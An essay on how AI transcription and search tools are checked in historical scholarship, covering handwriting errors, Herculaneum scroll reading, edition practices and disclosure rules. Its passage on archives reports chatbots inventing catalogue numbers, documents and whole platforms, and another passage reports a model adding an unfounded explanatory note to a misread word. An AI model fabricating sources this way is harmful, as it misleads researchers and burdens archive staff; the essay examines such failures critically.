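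Researchers cannot correct a result using the error rate alone. Suppose the project measures an income elasticity of 0.19 and 20 per cent of its links are false. If the elasticity among the false links is zero, the formula above gives a true value of about 0.24. If it is 0.15, as for one method in Bailey's study, the formula gives 0.20. The checked sample could help researchers decide between the two elasticities, but its 80 false links are too few to estimate that elasticity well.

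The person checking also needs more information than the program had. Someone who sees only the two census entries for Paul Coulter can only guess, as the program did. An economist can tolerate some wrong guesses if their overall effect is known, but a biographer of Paul Coulter would need a document that settles his case, such as a marriage certificate naming his parents.

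## Reading handwriting and hidden ink by machine

Someone had to read Paul Coulter's name from a handwritten census page before a program could compare it with other names. Machines now do much of this reading.

A language model that transcribes a page draws on what it has learned about the language as well as on the image, so its mistakes are often real words in sensible sentences. The programs that look for ink inside the burnt scrolls of Herculaneum largely avoid such mistakes because their developers trained them to tell ink from papyrus in tiny patches, without teaching them any Greek letters or words. Readable Greek in their output is therefore good evidence that they have found ink.

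### "Moose" for "Mooss"

A large language model writes out a page a few characters at a time, and each step depends on both the image and the text it has written so far. Roughly speaking,

probability of a reading ∝ fit with the ink × probability in this context,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the shapes on the page fit "Mooss" ten times better than "Moose", but "Moose" is a thousand times more common in such a sentence. The program will then favour "Moose" by a hundred to one. The ink usually decides on a clear page, but on a smudged one the context can decide almost everything.

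Context helps far more often than it hurts. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports a test of Google's Gemini 3 on about 10,000 words of English records from the 18th and 19th centuries. The character error rate was 1.67 per cent when every difference counted, and 0.69 per cent when differences in capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents, were ignored. Commercial services with expert transcribers guarantee an error rate of 1 per cent on legible text.

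Leaving aside capitals and punctuation, Gemini 3 got 139 words wrong. The team then transcribed the same pages with two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and marked every place where either of them differed from Gemini 3. Counting each difference as one word, the results were:

| | Words | Errors by Gemini 3 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one other model differs | 374 | 106 | 28% |
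| All three models agree | 9,686 | 33 | 0.34% |

Someone who checks only the marked places reads about 4 per cent of the text and can catch 76 per cent of the errors. This takes about an hour, assuming ten seconds for each place. Checking this way lowered the character error rate to 0.23 per cent, or 1.25 per cent when capitals and punctuation are included.

The team previously had a second model correct the first one's transcription. This worked with older models, but newer ones introduce about as many errors as they remove. Marking the disagreements works better because a person then looks at the image and decides.

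### Errors that three models share

In the remaining 33 errors, all three models made the same mistake. About a third are corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the manuscript has "Mooss". Three are misread dates or numbers. According to the post, none of the errors would change the meaning, but that is hard to accept for a misread date. Correcting an odd spelling can matter too if the word is a surname.

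If the three models had similar error rates and made their mistakes independently, the expected number of words that all three got wrong would be 0.03 in the whole test (10,060 × (139/10,060)³). The actual number was 33. The models were reading the same faded strokes, and they had probably learned English spelling from much the same texts. Two of the three also come from Google. As with the double transcription of Greek New Testament manuscripts, comparing the results can't reveal a mistake that every reader makes.

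The team could count the 33 shared errors only because it already had a correct text. In a new collection, somebody would have to check a sample of the words the models agree on. At one error in about 290 words, a sample of 3,000 would contain about ten errors.

The test found no invented passages, which older models sometimes produced. But it covered only 10,060 words, so the true rate could still be as high as about three per 10,000 words, or 3,000 in an archive of ten million words. The team also runs ArchivePearl, a transcription tool that includes this check. It tested the method only on English. A reader who works on Polish handwriting commented that no other model came close to Gemini there, so he could only compare one Gemini model with another.

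### Old letters made modern

Harder scripts give much worse results. *The Devil is in the Details* (2026), a draft article, compares programs on nine pages of Church Slavonic, the language of the Orthodox liturgy in Russia, from three 18th-century manuscripts. The character error rates were:

| Program | Basic letters only | Everything on the page | Accents and similar marks only |
|---|---|---|---|
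| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 24.0% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 24.7% | 35.6% | 95.5% |
| LightOn, trained further on Church Slavonic | 6.8% | 21.9% | 78.6% |
| Best Transkribus model | 17.2% | 22.8% | 31.1% |

LightOn is a far smaller model than Gemini or GPT-5, but it read the basic letters best because of its extra training. Transkribus, a platform for recognising handwriting, did badly mainly because it transcribed the painted borders of one manuscript as text. On the other six pages, its error rate for basic letters averaged about 9 per cent, similar to Gemini's. Transkribus was the only program that read most of the small marks above the letters correctly.

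Gemini and GPT-5 constantly replaced old letters with their modern equivalents, probably because most of the Cyrillic text in their training data was modern Russian. The result is easier to read but useless to a scholar who wants to date or place a manuscript by its spelling. A longer prompt that named three pairs of letters and told the models not to modernise lowered Gemini's error rate to 6.1 per cent and GPT-5's to 18.6 per cent. The experimenter wrote that prompt after seeing the errors on these same nine pages, so it may help less on others. It also made Gemini's transcription of one of the nine pages worse.

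In another experiment, GPT-4o read single letters cut from the pages, without their neighbours. GPT-5, which read whole pages, did better on many letters, especially those that scribes wrote in varying ways, but GPT-4o did better on a few distinctive ones. Because the models differed, the experiment can't show exactly how much context contributed, but the results fit the idea that context helps most with ambiguous shapes and sometimes leads a model to misread clear ones.

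### The priest who lost his name

In the visions of Zosimos, an ancient Greek alchemist, a priest describes being cut apart and remade as spirit. In the standard edition he begins, "I am Ion". A language model that read the passage from a tenth-century codex in Venice left out the name and wrote that a "fish-voiced one" asks to be left alone. The model gave *ichthyophōnos*, "fish-voiced", where the edition has *ischnophōnōs*, "in a thin voice". The model also added a note saying that the word probably refers to a "silent or aquatic-themed initiate".

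This example comes from Source Library's *The Fish-Voiced Priest* (2026). In a larger experiment reported there, the digital library had the same model transcribe all 393 text pages of the codex twice from the same images. The two transcriptions agreed on only about 62 per cent of the Greek words.

Wherever the two runs differ, at least one is wrong, unless the difference is only one of convention, such as whether to write out an abbreviation. If they differ on 38 per cent of the words, their average error rate is therefore at least 19 per cent. It could be far higher, since both runs may make the same mistake. We could conclude even less from high agreement, because a program that always changed "Mooss" to "Moose" would make that error in both runs and they would still agree.

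The 62 per cent figure is believable evidence that this model could not read these images, but poor evidence about machine reading of Greek manuscripts in general. Source Library wrote the note with AI help and published it itself. The note doesn't name the model or explain how the comparison matched up the words. It attributes the "fish-voiced" error to one misread letter, although the two Greek words differ by several letters. The scans were also poor, with only 892 by 1,143 pixels for a whole page of small, heavily abbreviated script. Source Library admits that it can't separate the effect of the script from that of the images.

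Transkribus' *Chrysostomicus I*, a specialised model for Greek manuscripts of the 10th to 15th centuries, was available and would have been a useful comparison. It might also have performed poorly, since its training manuscripts have few abbreviations or joined letters.

The edition is a better guide to the passage, but it can't show exactly what is on the page. Marcellin Berthelot and Charles-Émile Ruelle based it on this codex in the 1880s, and they noted that the copies disagree about the priest's name. A specialist would still need a sharper photograph or the manuscript itself to tell which name this codex has.

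### Tracing the sheet inside a burnt roll

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus rolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Hundreds have never been opened, because unrolling them destroys them. The Vesuvius Challenge, a contest launched in 2023, offers prizes for methods of reading them from X-ray scans. By early 2024 it had awarded its main prize for 15 columns of text from the roll PHerc. Paris. 4.

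On 25 June 2026 the project announced that it had read all the surviving text of another roll, PHerc. 1667. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and says that every work identified in the scrolls so far survives nowhere else. A scholar therefore can't check a doubtful line against a second copy, as editors of the Babylonian hymn could.

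The team scanned the scroll in a fitted case at a synchrotron (a powerful X-ray source) in Grenoble. The scan is a three-dimensional image made of cubes, or voxels, each 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide. The scan of one scroll takes up about 20 terabytes.

Unwrapping the roll on a computer starts with a neural network, which marks the voxels that probably belong to the writing surface. Software fits a mesh to them, and people correct the mesh where it leaves the papyrus sheet. The manual work took about 25 hours for each of the 31 turns of PHerc. 1667, or roughly 775 hours in all. The software then flattens the mesh and samples 65 thin layers of the scan just above and below it.

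Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* puts the cost of the manual work at about $100 per square centimetre, which would come to some $123,000 for this small roll. Henderson (2025), in *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting*, proposes a method that fits a surface to the scroll automatically.

Where the papyrus is tightly packed, the mesh can slip from one layer to the next. A line of writing may then begin in one column and continue in another. All the letters would be real, so a reader could notice the mistake only if the sentence stopped making sense, which damaged sentences often do anyway. The team therefore checks the mesh against the original scan before anyone relies on the text.

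### Finding ink without any Greek

The scribes mostly used carbon ink, which looks almost the same as burnt papyrus in an X-ray. In 2023 a contestant, Casey Handmer, noticed that the ink can leave a faint crackled texture on the surface. Another contestant, Luke Farritor, trained a program on that texture and recovered the first word from a closed scroll, the Greek for "purple".

For PHerc. 1667, the team started with fragments from scrolls opened long ago. Infrared photographs clearly show the ink on these fragments. The team lined up the photographs with X-ray scans of the same fragments and trained a network to predict where the ink was from the scan alone.

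The network works on squares 0.6 millimetres wide, smaller than any letter on the roll, and its training included no letters, words or transcriptions, so it can't complete a half-visible word. After training on the fragments alone, it already showed some traces of ink in PHerc. 1667.

To bring out more of the writing, an expert refined the network's more promising predictions. The team then trained the network on them as if they were correct and ran it again. The team repeated this five times, using three columns of the roll.

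A loop like this can reinforce its own mistakes. An expert who recognises half a letter might also mark the missing half, which would bring back the knowledge of Greek that the design is meant to exclude. To test the method, the team trained on one column and held out another. More text appeared in the held-out column as the training labels grew. This is encouraging, but the team judged it by eye, since nobody has an independent record of the ink there, so the test doesn't show how often letters are wrong. Running the whole process on an opened fragment, with its photograph hidden until the end, could measure that error rate.

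The version of the paper that Angelotti and colleagues released with the announcement said that the small window "removes any risk" of predictions based on knowledge of words. The current version says, more accurately, that the window limits the scope for such predictions.

The text is better evidence. One sentence in column 17 runs over six lines and says that we will not grasp what we seek if we depart from our own nature. Four of its words break at the end of a line and continue correctly at the start of the next, on the other side of the column. A network that processes 0.6 millimetres at a time is very unlikely to have produced those continuations by accident.

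This argument works best for long, clear passages. The network could still misclassify a papyrus fibre as ink, and one extra stroke can turn an omicron (Ο) into a theta (Θ). The argument also doesn't apply to the people reading the output, who know Greek very well and may see a likely word in a few ambiguous strokes.

PHerc. Paris. 4 provides a check that relies less on readers. In a new scan, its ink is visible to the naked eye as bright deposits on the papyrus, and it matches the text that contestants had recovered from an older, coarser scan. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) calls this an independent confirmation. The program that marks ink throughout the new scan is not fully independent, because it was trained partly on people's markings on flattened images of this and other scrolls, but anyone can look at the deposits in the raw scan. The match is good evidence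 that the earlier reading was real, but it is weaker support for readings of PHerc. 1667, where the ink is much harder to see.

### What the papyrologists read

Angelotti and colleagues accepted a reading only if the mesh fitted the papyrus closely, the letters looked the same in repeated images, and the papyrologists had either endorsed it independently or agreed on it after discussion. Requiring repeated images has the weakness already described, because the images all come from the same scans and closely related programs.

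Nine papyrologists worked on the transcription without using AI to read or translate the Greek. According to the list of contributions, one concentrated on columns 1 to 12 and another on columns 13 to 22, so there were probably not nine separate readings of every column. The paper also doesn't report how often they disagreed at first. Publishing their initial readings would show which words everyone saw and which ones some accepted only after a colleague suggested them.

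The "complete" reading covers a small part of the original book. Earlier attempts to open the roll destroyed its outer layers, leaving a core 8 centimetres high and 2 across. In a University of Kentucky press release, the lead papyrologist, Federica Nicolardi, says scholars in the 1980s gave it a readability score of zero. The team has recovered the lower parts of 22 columns, though the first four contain only traces. Ink is visible but undeciphered on 33 of the roughly 860 square centimetres of preserved surface.

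The text is about ethics, particularly whether people can become morally perfect. Its ideas, its vocabulary and its mention of Aristocreon, the nephew and pupil of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, suggest a Stoic work. The title and the author's name are lost.

Some readings have already changed since the announcement, partly because scholars at the conference where the team presented them made suggestions:

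| Passage | Version released with the announcement | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Column 12 | a damaged word left open | "offspring" |
| Column 16 | perhaps *logos*, "reason" or "account" | "the small" |
| Column 21 | "being greatly wise and celebrated" | "being arrogant and feeling haughty" |
| Date of the roll | 2nd century BC, possibly very late 3rd | late 3rd or early 2nd century BC |

In column 16, the papyrologists revised their reading of damaged letters. In column 21, they kept the letters of the main phrase but changed its translation from praise to criticism. No ink detector, however accurate, could have helped with the translation. The scroll's estimated date depends on the handwriting and on when Aristocreon was active. The Jerusalem Post's *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*, a Reuters report, gives the date as 200–300 BCE without mentioning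 the uncertainty.

The word translated "offspring" in column 12 is *tekna*, with its first letter restored. If the kappa were a chi, the word would look like a form of *technē*, "art" or "skill", which the text discusses a few columns later. A language model that used the context could easily choose the wrong word here, and so could a papyrologist, but the current text follows the surviving kappa.

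### How one wrong letter spreads

The team also found the title of a third roll, PHerc. 139, which they read as *On Gods*, Book 8, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. The book number is a single Greek letter, an eta with a line above it, and the predicted ink in this roll is blurred. Until now, scholars had securely identified only the first book of the work under this title, and the new evidence that it had at least eight depends on that one letter. The image is published, so anyone can check the reading.

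Historians who search millions of transcribed pages can't check each letter in this way. If a program misreads a share *c* of characters at random, the chance of at least one error in a name of *n* letters is 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. For an eight-letter name, this gives:

| Character error rate | Error in one record | Error in at least one of two records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (Gemini 3 on English, after human checking) | 2% | 4% |
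| 0.69% (Gemini 3 on English, before checking) | 5% | 10% |
| 6.1% (Gemini 3 Flash on Church Slavonic, longer prompt) | 40% | 63% |

In practice, errors cluster in difficult words, so most words are read more accurately than this. Names may be read less accurately, because context gives little help in deciding between names like Coulter and Courter.

A search for the exact name will miss the damaged records, and the historian cannot see what is missing. *The Devil is in the Details* mentions an earlier experiment in which GPT extracted the relationships between manuscripts from an error-filled transcription of a Latin text. Misread letters rarely mattered unless they were in the labels that identify the manuscripts, and then GPT was more likely to miss a relationship than to report a false one. Similarly, a search for Ion in the AI transcription of the alchemical codex would miss him in this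 passage.

Approximate matching can recover some of these names, but it also produces more false matches. It would not help with Ion, because "fish-voiced" is nothing like his name. A misreading can also create an exact match. If a program reads "Courter" as "Coulter" in the 1940 census, a strict rule may link him to the boy from Iowa without marking the link as uncertain.

Machine misreadings can also distort collation. Suppose a program misreads the same rare word as "fish-voiced" in two manuscripts, while a person transcribes a third correctly. The collation will show two witnesses sharing an error, the same kind of evidence that links the *Heliand* manuscripts. A program that repeatedly replaces rare words with familiar ones could produce dozens of shared errors in manuscripts that are not closely related. An editor who opened the two images would see the mistake at once, but might not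 open them because the collation table would look normal.

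## Rules and working practices that leave the decision to a scholar

An editor who knows that a program transcribed two of three manuscripts has a reason to check the images before trusting an error the two share. Scholars have therefore proposed ways to record what a machine suggested, who accepted it and on what evidence. These records help only if the person who accepted a suggestion checked it, and there is little evidence about how well experts do that.

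### Who proposed it and who accepted it

Most digital editions use the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a shared set of tags for marking up texts. Henze-Digital's *att.global.responsibility*, a page of encoding rules for an edition of the composer Hans Werner Henze's letters, describes two optional labels for any change an editor makes, one for who is responsible and one for the degree of certainty. In the page's example, an editor corrects "cheesemakers" to "peacemakers" with high certainty.

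*Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility*, a chapter of the TEI guidelines, explains how to record exactly what is in doubt. In "Elizabeth went to Essex", Essex could be the county or the earl, so an editor may be sure of the word but unsure whether to tag it as a place.

When a program proposes a reading, the edition should name both the program and the scholar who accepted it. Naming the scholar makes someone responsible for the text, and naming the program lets others find the restorations it influenced if it later turns out to favour one formula too strongly. The scholar should also judge independently how certain the reading is, since a program like Ithaca may give a restoration a high probability partly because earlier editors guessed the same words.

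*The Sixth Generation of the Perseus Digital Library* (2024) describes a way to credit very small contributions, such as the grammatical analysis of a single sentence. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) does something similar for AI by describing its role in particular passages. This is much more useful to a reader of an edition than a general statement that the editor used AI.

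### Keeping machine output separate

*Stoicheia* (2026), which presents another program for restoring ancient Greek, gives a good reason to keep proposals out of the edited text. A fluent restoration looks like part of an edition, so scholars may adopt it without independent argument and later cite it as if it rested on evidence. The program's own corpus shows how mixed texts can become, since software has already repaired most of it.

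The simplest arrangement is to keep the program's output in one file and the checked text in another. Cummings describes the editor's dilemma of whether to improve a script or correct its output by hand. If the script later proves faulty, the hand corrections have to be repeated. Keeping them in their own file can save work, because the editor can apply most of them to the new output. For library catalogues, Cummings accepts that staff may not have time to review every machine-written summary, but he wants unreviewed ones to be prominently labelled.

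Publishing the rejected candidates would also help, because otherwise the next scholar to run the program has to reject the same false matches again. Fadhil and Jiménez came close to this when they listed sixteen fragments they had left out of the *Hymn to Babylon*. A list of rejected candidates also shows how strict the editor was, since accepting 95 of 100 suggestions is very different from accepting 95 of 594.

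Cummings discusses a more ambitious tool that would record how and why editors make each decision. Developers could use these records to train better assistants, though he expects editors to suspect that others would then think the tool could replace editors.

### A model entry

Suppose an inscription with its letters in a regular grid preserves "resolved by the Council" and then has a gap. The note on the restoration might look like this (the stone, the people and the program are invented):

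| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | resolved by the Council [and the People] |
| What survives | "Council" is complete; M. Weiss counted 11 missing letters on the stone, 4 March 2026 |
| Editor's first proposal | "and the People" (Weiss, before running the program) |
| Program's proposals | 1. "of the Five Hundred"; 2. "and the People" (Program R, version 2.1, 5 March 2026, gap length left open; input and full list in the data file) |
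| Parallels | Two decrees from the same city, with both phrases preserved on the stone |
| Rejected | "of the Five Hundred", which needs 14 letters in Greek |
| Decision | Weiss accepts "and the People", high certainty; L. Duarte agrees after checking the photograph |

Printing all this for every gap would make a book unreadable, so an editor might print the text and the decision and put the rest online. A reader who doubts the restoration can count the letters again. If someone finds a fault in version 2.1, the editors can search for every restoration that version proposed.

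The version number doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. Beshero-Bondar, whom Cummings quotes, warns that a commercial model may change with next month's update, and its owner may also withdraw it. Saving the full output therefore matters more than saving the prompt.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Weiss wrote down a restoration before running the program because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. For this reason, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back an AI's decision until the end. The same order should work for a difficult restoration. The editor can still learn from the program's list afterwards, as the experts using Apollo did when it suggested the name Germanos for a gap in the tax receipt.

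It would not suit a search through half a million pairs of fragments, because nobody can judge that many unaided. In such a search, the project could at least hide the program's scores.

In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) proposes showing the reviewer two conflicting suggestions. Two models read each field of a page from an 1887 French medical directory. If their readings match, the system accepts the result; otherwise the reviewer looks at the image and decides. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring because the reviewer has no single answer to accept.

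In a test on 380 fields, two teams worked in parallel, each with its own pair of models, and a final reviewer settled their differences. Two errors remained, for a final word error rate of 0.3 per cent. The second round caught an entire entry that one of the human reviewers had accidentally left blank.

This is a very good result for one page, but the error rate alone can't show whether anchoring fell. That would require a comparison with reviewers who saw only one reading. The final reviewer had also worked on one of the two teams, so the review was not independent. Agreement between models can also hide an error they share, as Generative History found with English handwriting.

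### Fewer mistakes, but more dangerous ones

*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) shows why error rates can't replace checking the manuscript. Three medievalists judged a program's transcription of a difficult legal record, which had 24 errors in 161 words, and a version corrected by Gemini, which had 10. They still thought the corrected version might mislead researchers where the uncorrected one would not. Readers may return to the manuscript when an error produces nonsense, but they have less reason to check a wrong word that seems plausible.

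*An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) reports similar problems with Latin court records. The models sometimes replaced one plausible name with another, or confidently gave the wrong date or place. But in one case the machine's transcription was more detailed than the abridged scholarly version used to score it, so anyone checking only against that version might have counted correct words as errors.

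*Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives, expects historians to examine the original documents because their professional standards already require it. But nobody can look directly at the writing in the Herculaneum rolls. Cummings cites the papyrologist James Brusuelas, who argues that scholars can trust such a text only if they have data describing the whole process that produced it.

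### What journals ask authors to disclose

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) reports that major journals commonly refuse to list an AI model as an author and hold the human authors responsible for the work. The journals' disclosure rules are inconsistent. The paper describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to require disclosure only when authors use AI intentionally and it substantially affects the text or conclusions. Disclosing the use of AI to find references would be optional.

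This distinction works badly for some philological claims. If a program finds a parallel and the editor reads both passages, it may not matter much how the parallel was found. But if the editor writes that a phrase occurs nowhere else, the claim depends on how thoroughly the program searched. Mirończuk's own distinction handles this better. He treats collecting possible sources as routine as long as the author assesses each one and doesn't treat the list as complete. Once the output becomes a basis for deciding what to claim, the author needs to be able to explain and defend that claim.

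Few authors disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70 per cent had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Signs of AI-assisted writing increased about as fast in these journals as in those without policies. Of the 75,000 papers published since 2023 whose full text they analysed, only 76 explicitly disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate was rising, and Mirończuk gives it as 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Many authors may not have used AI, or may have used it only in ways their journal did not ask them to report. The papers also come from many fields, so they are not specific evidence about humanities journals.

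Authors may have a reason not to disclose that they used a language model. Mirończuk cites an experiment in which 402 members of the American public trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than to a PhD student. The participants did not learn how the researcher had checked the results. Disclosure might reduce trust less if it described those checks.

*Verification &amp; Citation*, a guide for historians, recommends keeping a record that includes the date, the model, the interface, the prompt, what the historian used from the answer and how they verified it. The guide allows a check of 10 to 20 per cent for routine summaries but calls for historians to check every factual claim they publish. It also recommends checking whether automatic cleaning has removed something significant, such as an old spelling.

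Scholarly editors have begun to discuss their own standards. *When it was 2024* (Pollin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held by the Institute for Documentology and Scholarly Editing and concludes that the field needs standard ways to evaluate AI output. In one experiment, two editors gave a program their tables of Goethe's poems to convert in small portions, which made the work easier for a person to supervise.

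### Requests for records that never existed

Archives, by contrast, have to deal with AI output they did not ask for. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in December 2025 about archival references invented by chatbots. ICRC's *Important notice* explains that chatbots may make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms, and that they tend to answer even when the archive has nothing on the subject. The notice also assures users that a missing document does not mean the ICRC is withholding it. heise online's *AI* describes the ICRC as the latest of a growing number of institutions to raise the problem publicly.

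It is hard to prove that a reference is false. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the local radio station WCMU (2026) that she can only say where an article should be and that she can't see it there. A reference to an unpublished letter is even harder to disprove, because there may be no journal volume to check, and the letter could be at another institution or the user could have copied the reference incorrectly.

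*New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6 per cent of ChatGPT's academic references were invented. That is reassuring for well-known literature, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT would be as accurate about an archival letter that hardly anyone has cited.

Staff bear most of the burden. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that the library estimates 15 per cent of its emailed reference questions are now generated by ChatGPT. Only some of these contain invented references. But if a library received 2,000 questions a year and spent half an hour on each of the 300 generated by ChatGPT, this would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

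Falls expects her library to ask users to check their sources and to disclose which ones came from AI. It will probably also limit how long staff spend on verification. These measures seem reasonable, though a strict time limit could hurt someone whose reference is genuine but badly copied. Other archives may have little capacity to spare. ICRC's *Safeguarding archives* announces that its audiovisual archives can't answer individual requests for now because of a restructuring.

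Users can do much of the checking themselves. The ICRC directs them to its online catalogue and to published works that cite its records. *Verification &amp; Citation* adds that finding the source is not enough, because a chatbot may cite a real article but misrepresent its argument.

### Do experts catch wrong suggestions?

No published study appears to have measured how often philologists or historians accept a program's wrong suggestions. *Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities* (2024) listed scholars' biases in working with AI as an open question. The experiments with Ithaca and Aeneas measured people's accuracy with a program's help, but an accuracy rate doesn't show how many of their remaining mistakes the program had suggested.

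Studies of other groups give some reason for concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct an error when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a restoration also takes more effort than accepting it, because the editor has to think of a better one, though philologists may well be more careful than the people in the experiment. Yi cites a study by Schroeder and colleagues in which seeing a language model's labels made people more confident and more inclined to agree with the model, but no faster.

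Reviewers don't always accept a program's output. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023) asked people to review 90,000 occupation codes that a program had read from the Norwegian census of 1950. The reviewers changed 63 per cent of the codes and confirmed 32 per cent. These must have been unusually difficult codes, since the program was 97 per cent accurate overall. When several people reviewed the same image, they agreed 86 per cent of the time.

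But the project had 2.3 million codes in all. If 3 per cent of the unreviewed ones were wrong, about 66,000 errors remained. The program also made more mistakes with rare occupations, so a historian who studies one should check more of its codes.

People may also judge machine output too harshly. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the number of changes experts made to a text depended on who they thought had written it. It also cites experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred identical text when it was labelled as human-written, even if the label was false. Editions should identify for readers which proposals came from a program, but it may be better to hide this from reviewers until they have decided whether to accept them.

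Even a careful expert can let through many errors if most of the candidates are false. Take the invented search from earlier, which reported 95 true pairs of fragments and 499 false ones. If the reviewer accepts all the true pairs, the published list depends on how many false ones get through:

| False pairs that the reviewer accepts | False pairs published | Share of the published list that is false |
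|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5% |
| 5% | 25 | 21% |
| 20% | 100 | 51% |

A project can estimate the percentage in the first column by planting known false pairs in the reviewer's list. It should also plant some near the end, when the reviewer may be tired.

### Time, practice and qualifications

At five minutes each, checking the 594 pairs would take about 50 hours. Whittle, O'Sullivan and Pidd (2023), in *AI and the Editor*, acknowledge that manual validation slows editing at first but expect AI to make it faster overall, though they give no timings. The saving is most plausible in a search, where the program removes thousands of candidates that nobody has to read. It is less certain when an expert has to decide on a single restoration, because the expert still has to look for parallels after reading a suggestion.

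Scholars may also lose the skills they need for checking. Mirończuk cites the argument that researchers build and maintain their competence by doing tasks such as writing and summarising literature. He also cites Messeri and Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which researchers think they understand more than they do.

Reading old handwriting may work the same way. Students who only correct machine transcriptions get less practice at reading a page with no suggestions, but they may see many more pages, and it isn't obvious which matters more. A project could ask students to transcribe some pages unaided, which would give them practice and let the edition's editors measure the program's error rate.

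Who counts as qualified depends on what they are checking. Cummings would trust AI output only as far as the scholar could have produced it by hand. Mirończuk thinks the scholar has to understand and defend the resulting claim but need not be able to produce the result from scratch. The two standards hardly differ for a doubtful letter, because anyone who can defend the reading can also read the script. Mirończuk's standard is more practical for a search through 85,000 sentences, which no one could do by hand. A Latinist can still judge the pairs the search finds and read the published tests to see how many it is likely to miss.

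A qualified checker does not have to be an academic. *Connection Makes Quality* (Brumfield, 2024) discusses volunteers who transcribed 1865–1903 Gothenburg police reports for the Swedish National Archives. Researchers who studied the project challenged the common view that volunteers who know the subject introduce bias.

A reader's knowledge can still lead them to see the word they expect instead of the one on the page. A post by the transcription platform FromThePage discusses comparing an expert's transcript with one by somebody who doesn't know what to expect. The writer finds the idea of hiring "illiterate" transcribers repellent but thinks handwriting-recognition software might do the job if its mistakes differ from the expert's. Software that relies little on knowledge of the language would probably work better for this than a large language model, which also favors likely words.

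### Laubmann's 6,381 pages

All these practices take time, and most historical documents have no editor. The German ornithologist Alfred Laubmann (1886–1965) left 35 field diaries with 6,381 pages. *Epistemic Values, Reliability and Trust*, a talk given in Edinburgh in July 2026, proposed an "AI-born edition" of the diaries, in which programs would transcribe them, establish the text and add notes. The edition would be inaccurate by design, but the speakers expected it to be useful for most research questions and far better value for money than a traditional one.

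The talk's abstract presents this as a hypothesis. The speakers planned to test it by comparing the Laubmann edition with the careful edition of Alexander von Humboldt's travel notebooks and measuring misread words and missed names. The plan also allows for words that are not in the manuscript but are close enough in meaning not to affect the historical interpretation.

At half an hour a page, transcribing and checking the diaries would take one person about 3,200 hours, or a little over a year and a half. That is possible, but Laubmann is one of a great many people whose papers nobody has edited. McGovern and colleagues report that scholars have published less than a tenth of the surviving papyri in 150 years of work. Most of these documents will realistically have either an unchecked text or no text at all.

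The damage an error does depends on the question. Suppose Laubmann mentions a bird 40 times and the program misreads 10 per cent of the mentions. A historian would still find about 36 and could conclude that Laubmann saw the bird often. But if the program misread the earliest entry, the historian might get the date of the bird's first arrival in spring wrong. And if Laubmann mentioned the bird only once, the historian would have a 10 per cent chance of missing it altogether.

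*Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) similarly examines how much transcription error each of four papyrological tasks can tolerate. This is more useful than a single threshold, such as the convention it mentions that accuracy above 98 per cent is "good".

Closeness of meaning is a poor test for field notes. The redstart and the black redstart are different birds with similar names, and "several" is close to "seven". Confusing either pair might hardly change a general account of Laubmann's life, but it would make a count of birds wrong. The editors can't know every question later readers will ask, so they need to link each line to its image.

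Cummings would hesitate to call this an edition unless an editor had applied knowledge and judgement directly to the text. The label matters because readers expect somebody to have checked an edition. Under a different name, an unchecked text of the diaries could be very useful for finding passages, as long as historians check the image before quoting one. This moves much of the checking from the editor to the readers. If the project saves their corrections, later readers won't have to make them again.

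### Latin that nobody can correct by hand

Burns argues in *Is Agentic Philology an Oxymoron?* that some collections contain far more than people could ever check. He studies the Latin in language models' training data, much of which comes from scanned books that software read badly, and he puts the number of errors in the billions. In *Rebuilding the Library of Al3xandr!a*, he describes one collection with an advertised 34 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Latin, more than 5,000 times as much as the Perseus Digital Library. Some of it is good Latin, and some of it looks like "fim ego exf€r$mJkm)iMdem".

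Correcting just one billion errors at ten seconds each would take one person almost 1,400 working years. Burns therefore asks philologists to consider AI agents that would correct the texts without a person approving each change. He acknowledges that this conflicts with philologists' expectations about authority and control, and calls for more critical discussion of such methods.

He is right about the scale. Developers already train models on the corrupted versions, so leaving the texts alone would not preserve a trustworthy original either. Whittle and colleagues had this kind of damage in mind when they warned that a rush to AI could repeat the mistakes of mass digitisation.

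An agent could turn obviously garbled text into fluent Latin that nobody wrote. A reader can see that "exf€r$mJkm" is damaged, but might quote a fluent invented sentence. An agent might also replace an unusual medieval spelling with the classical one, and a model trained on the result would then underestimate how common the unusual spelling was.

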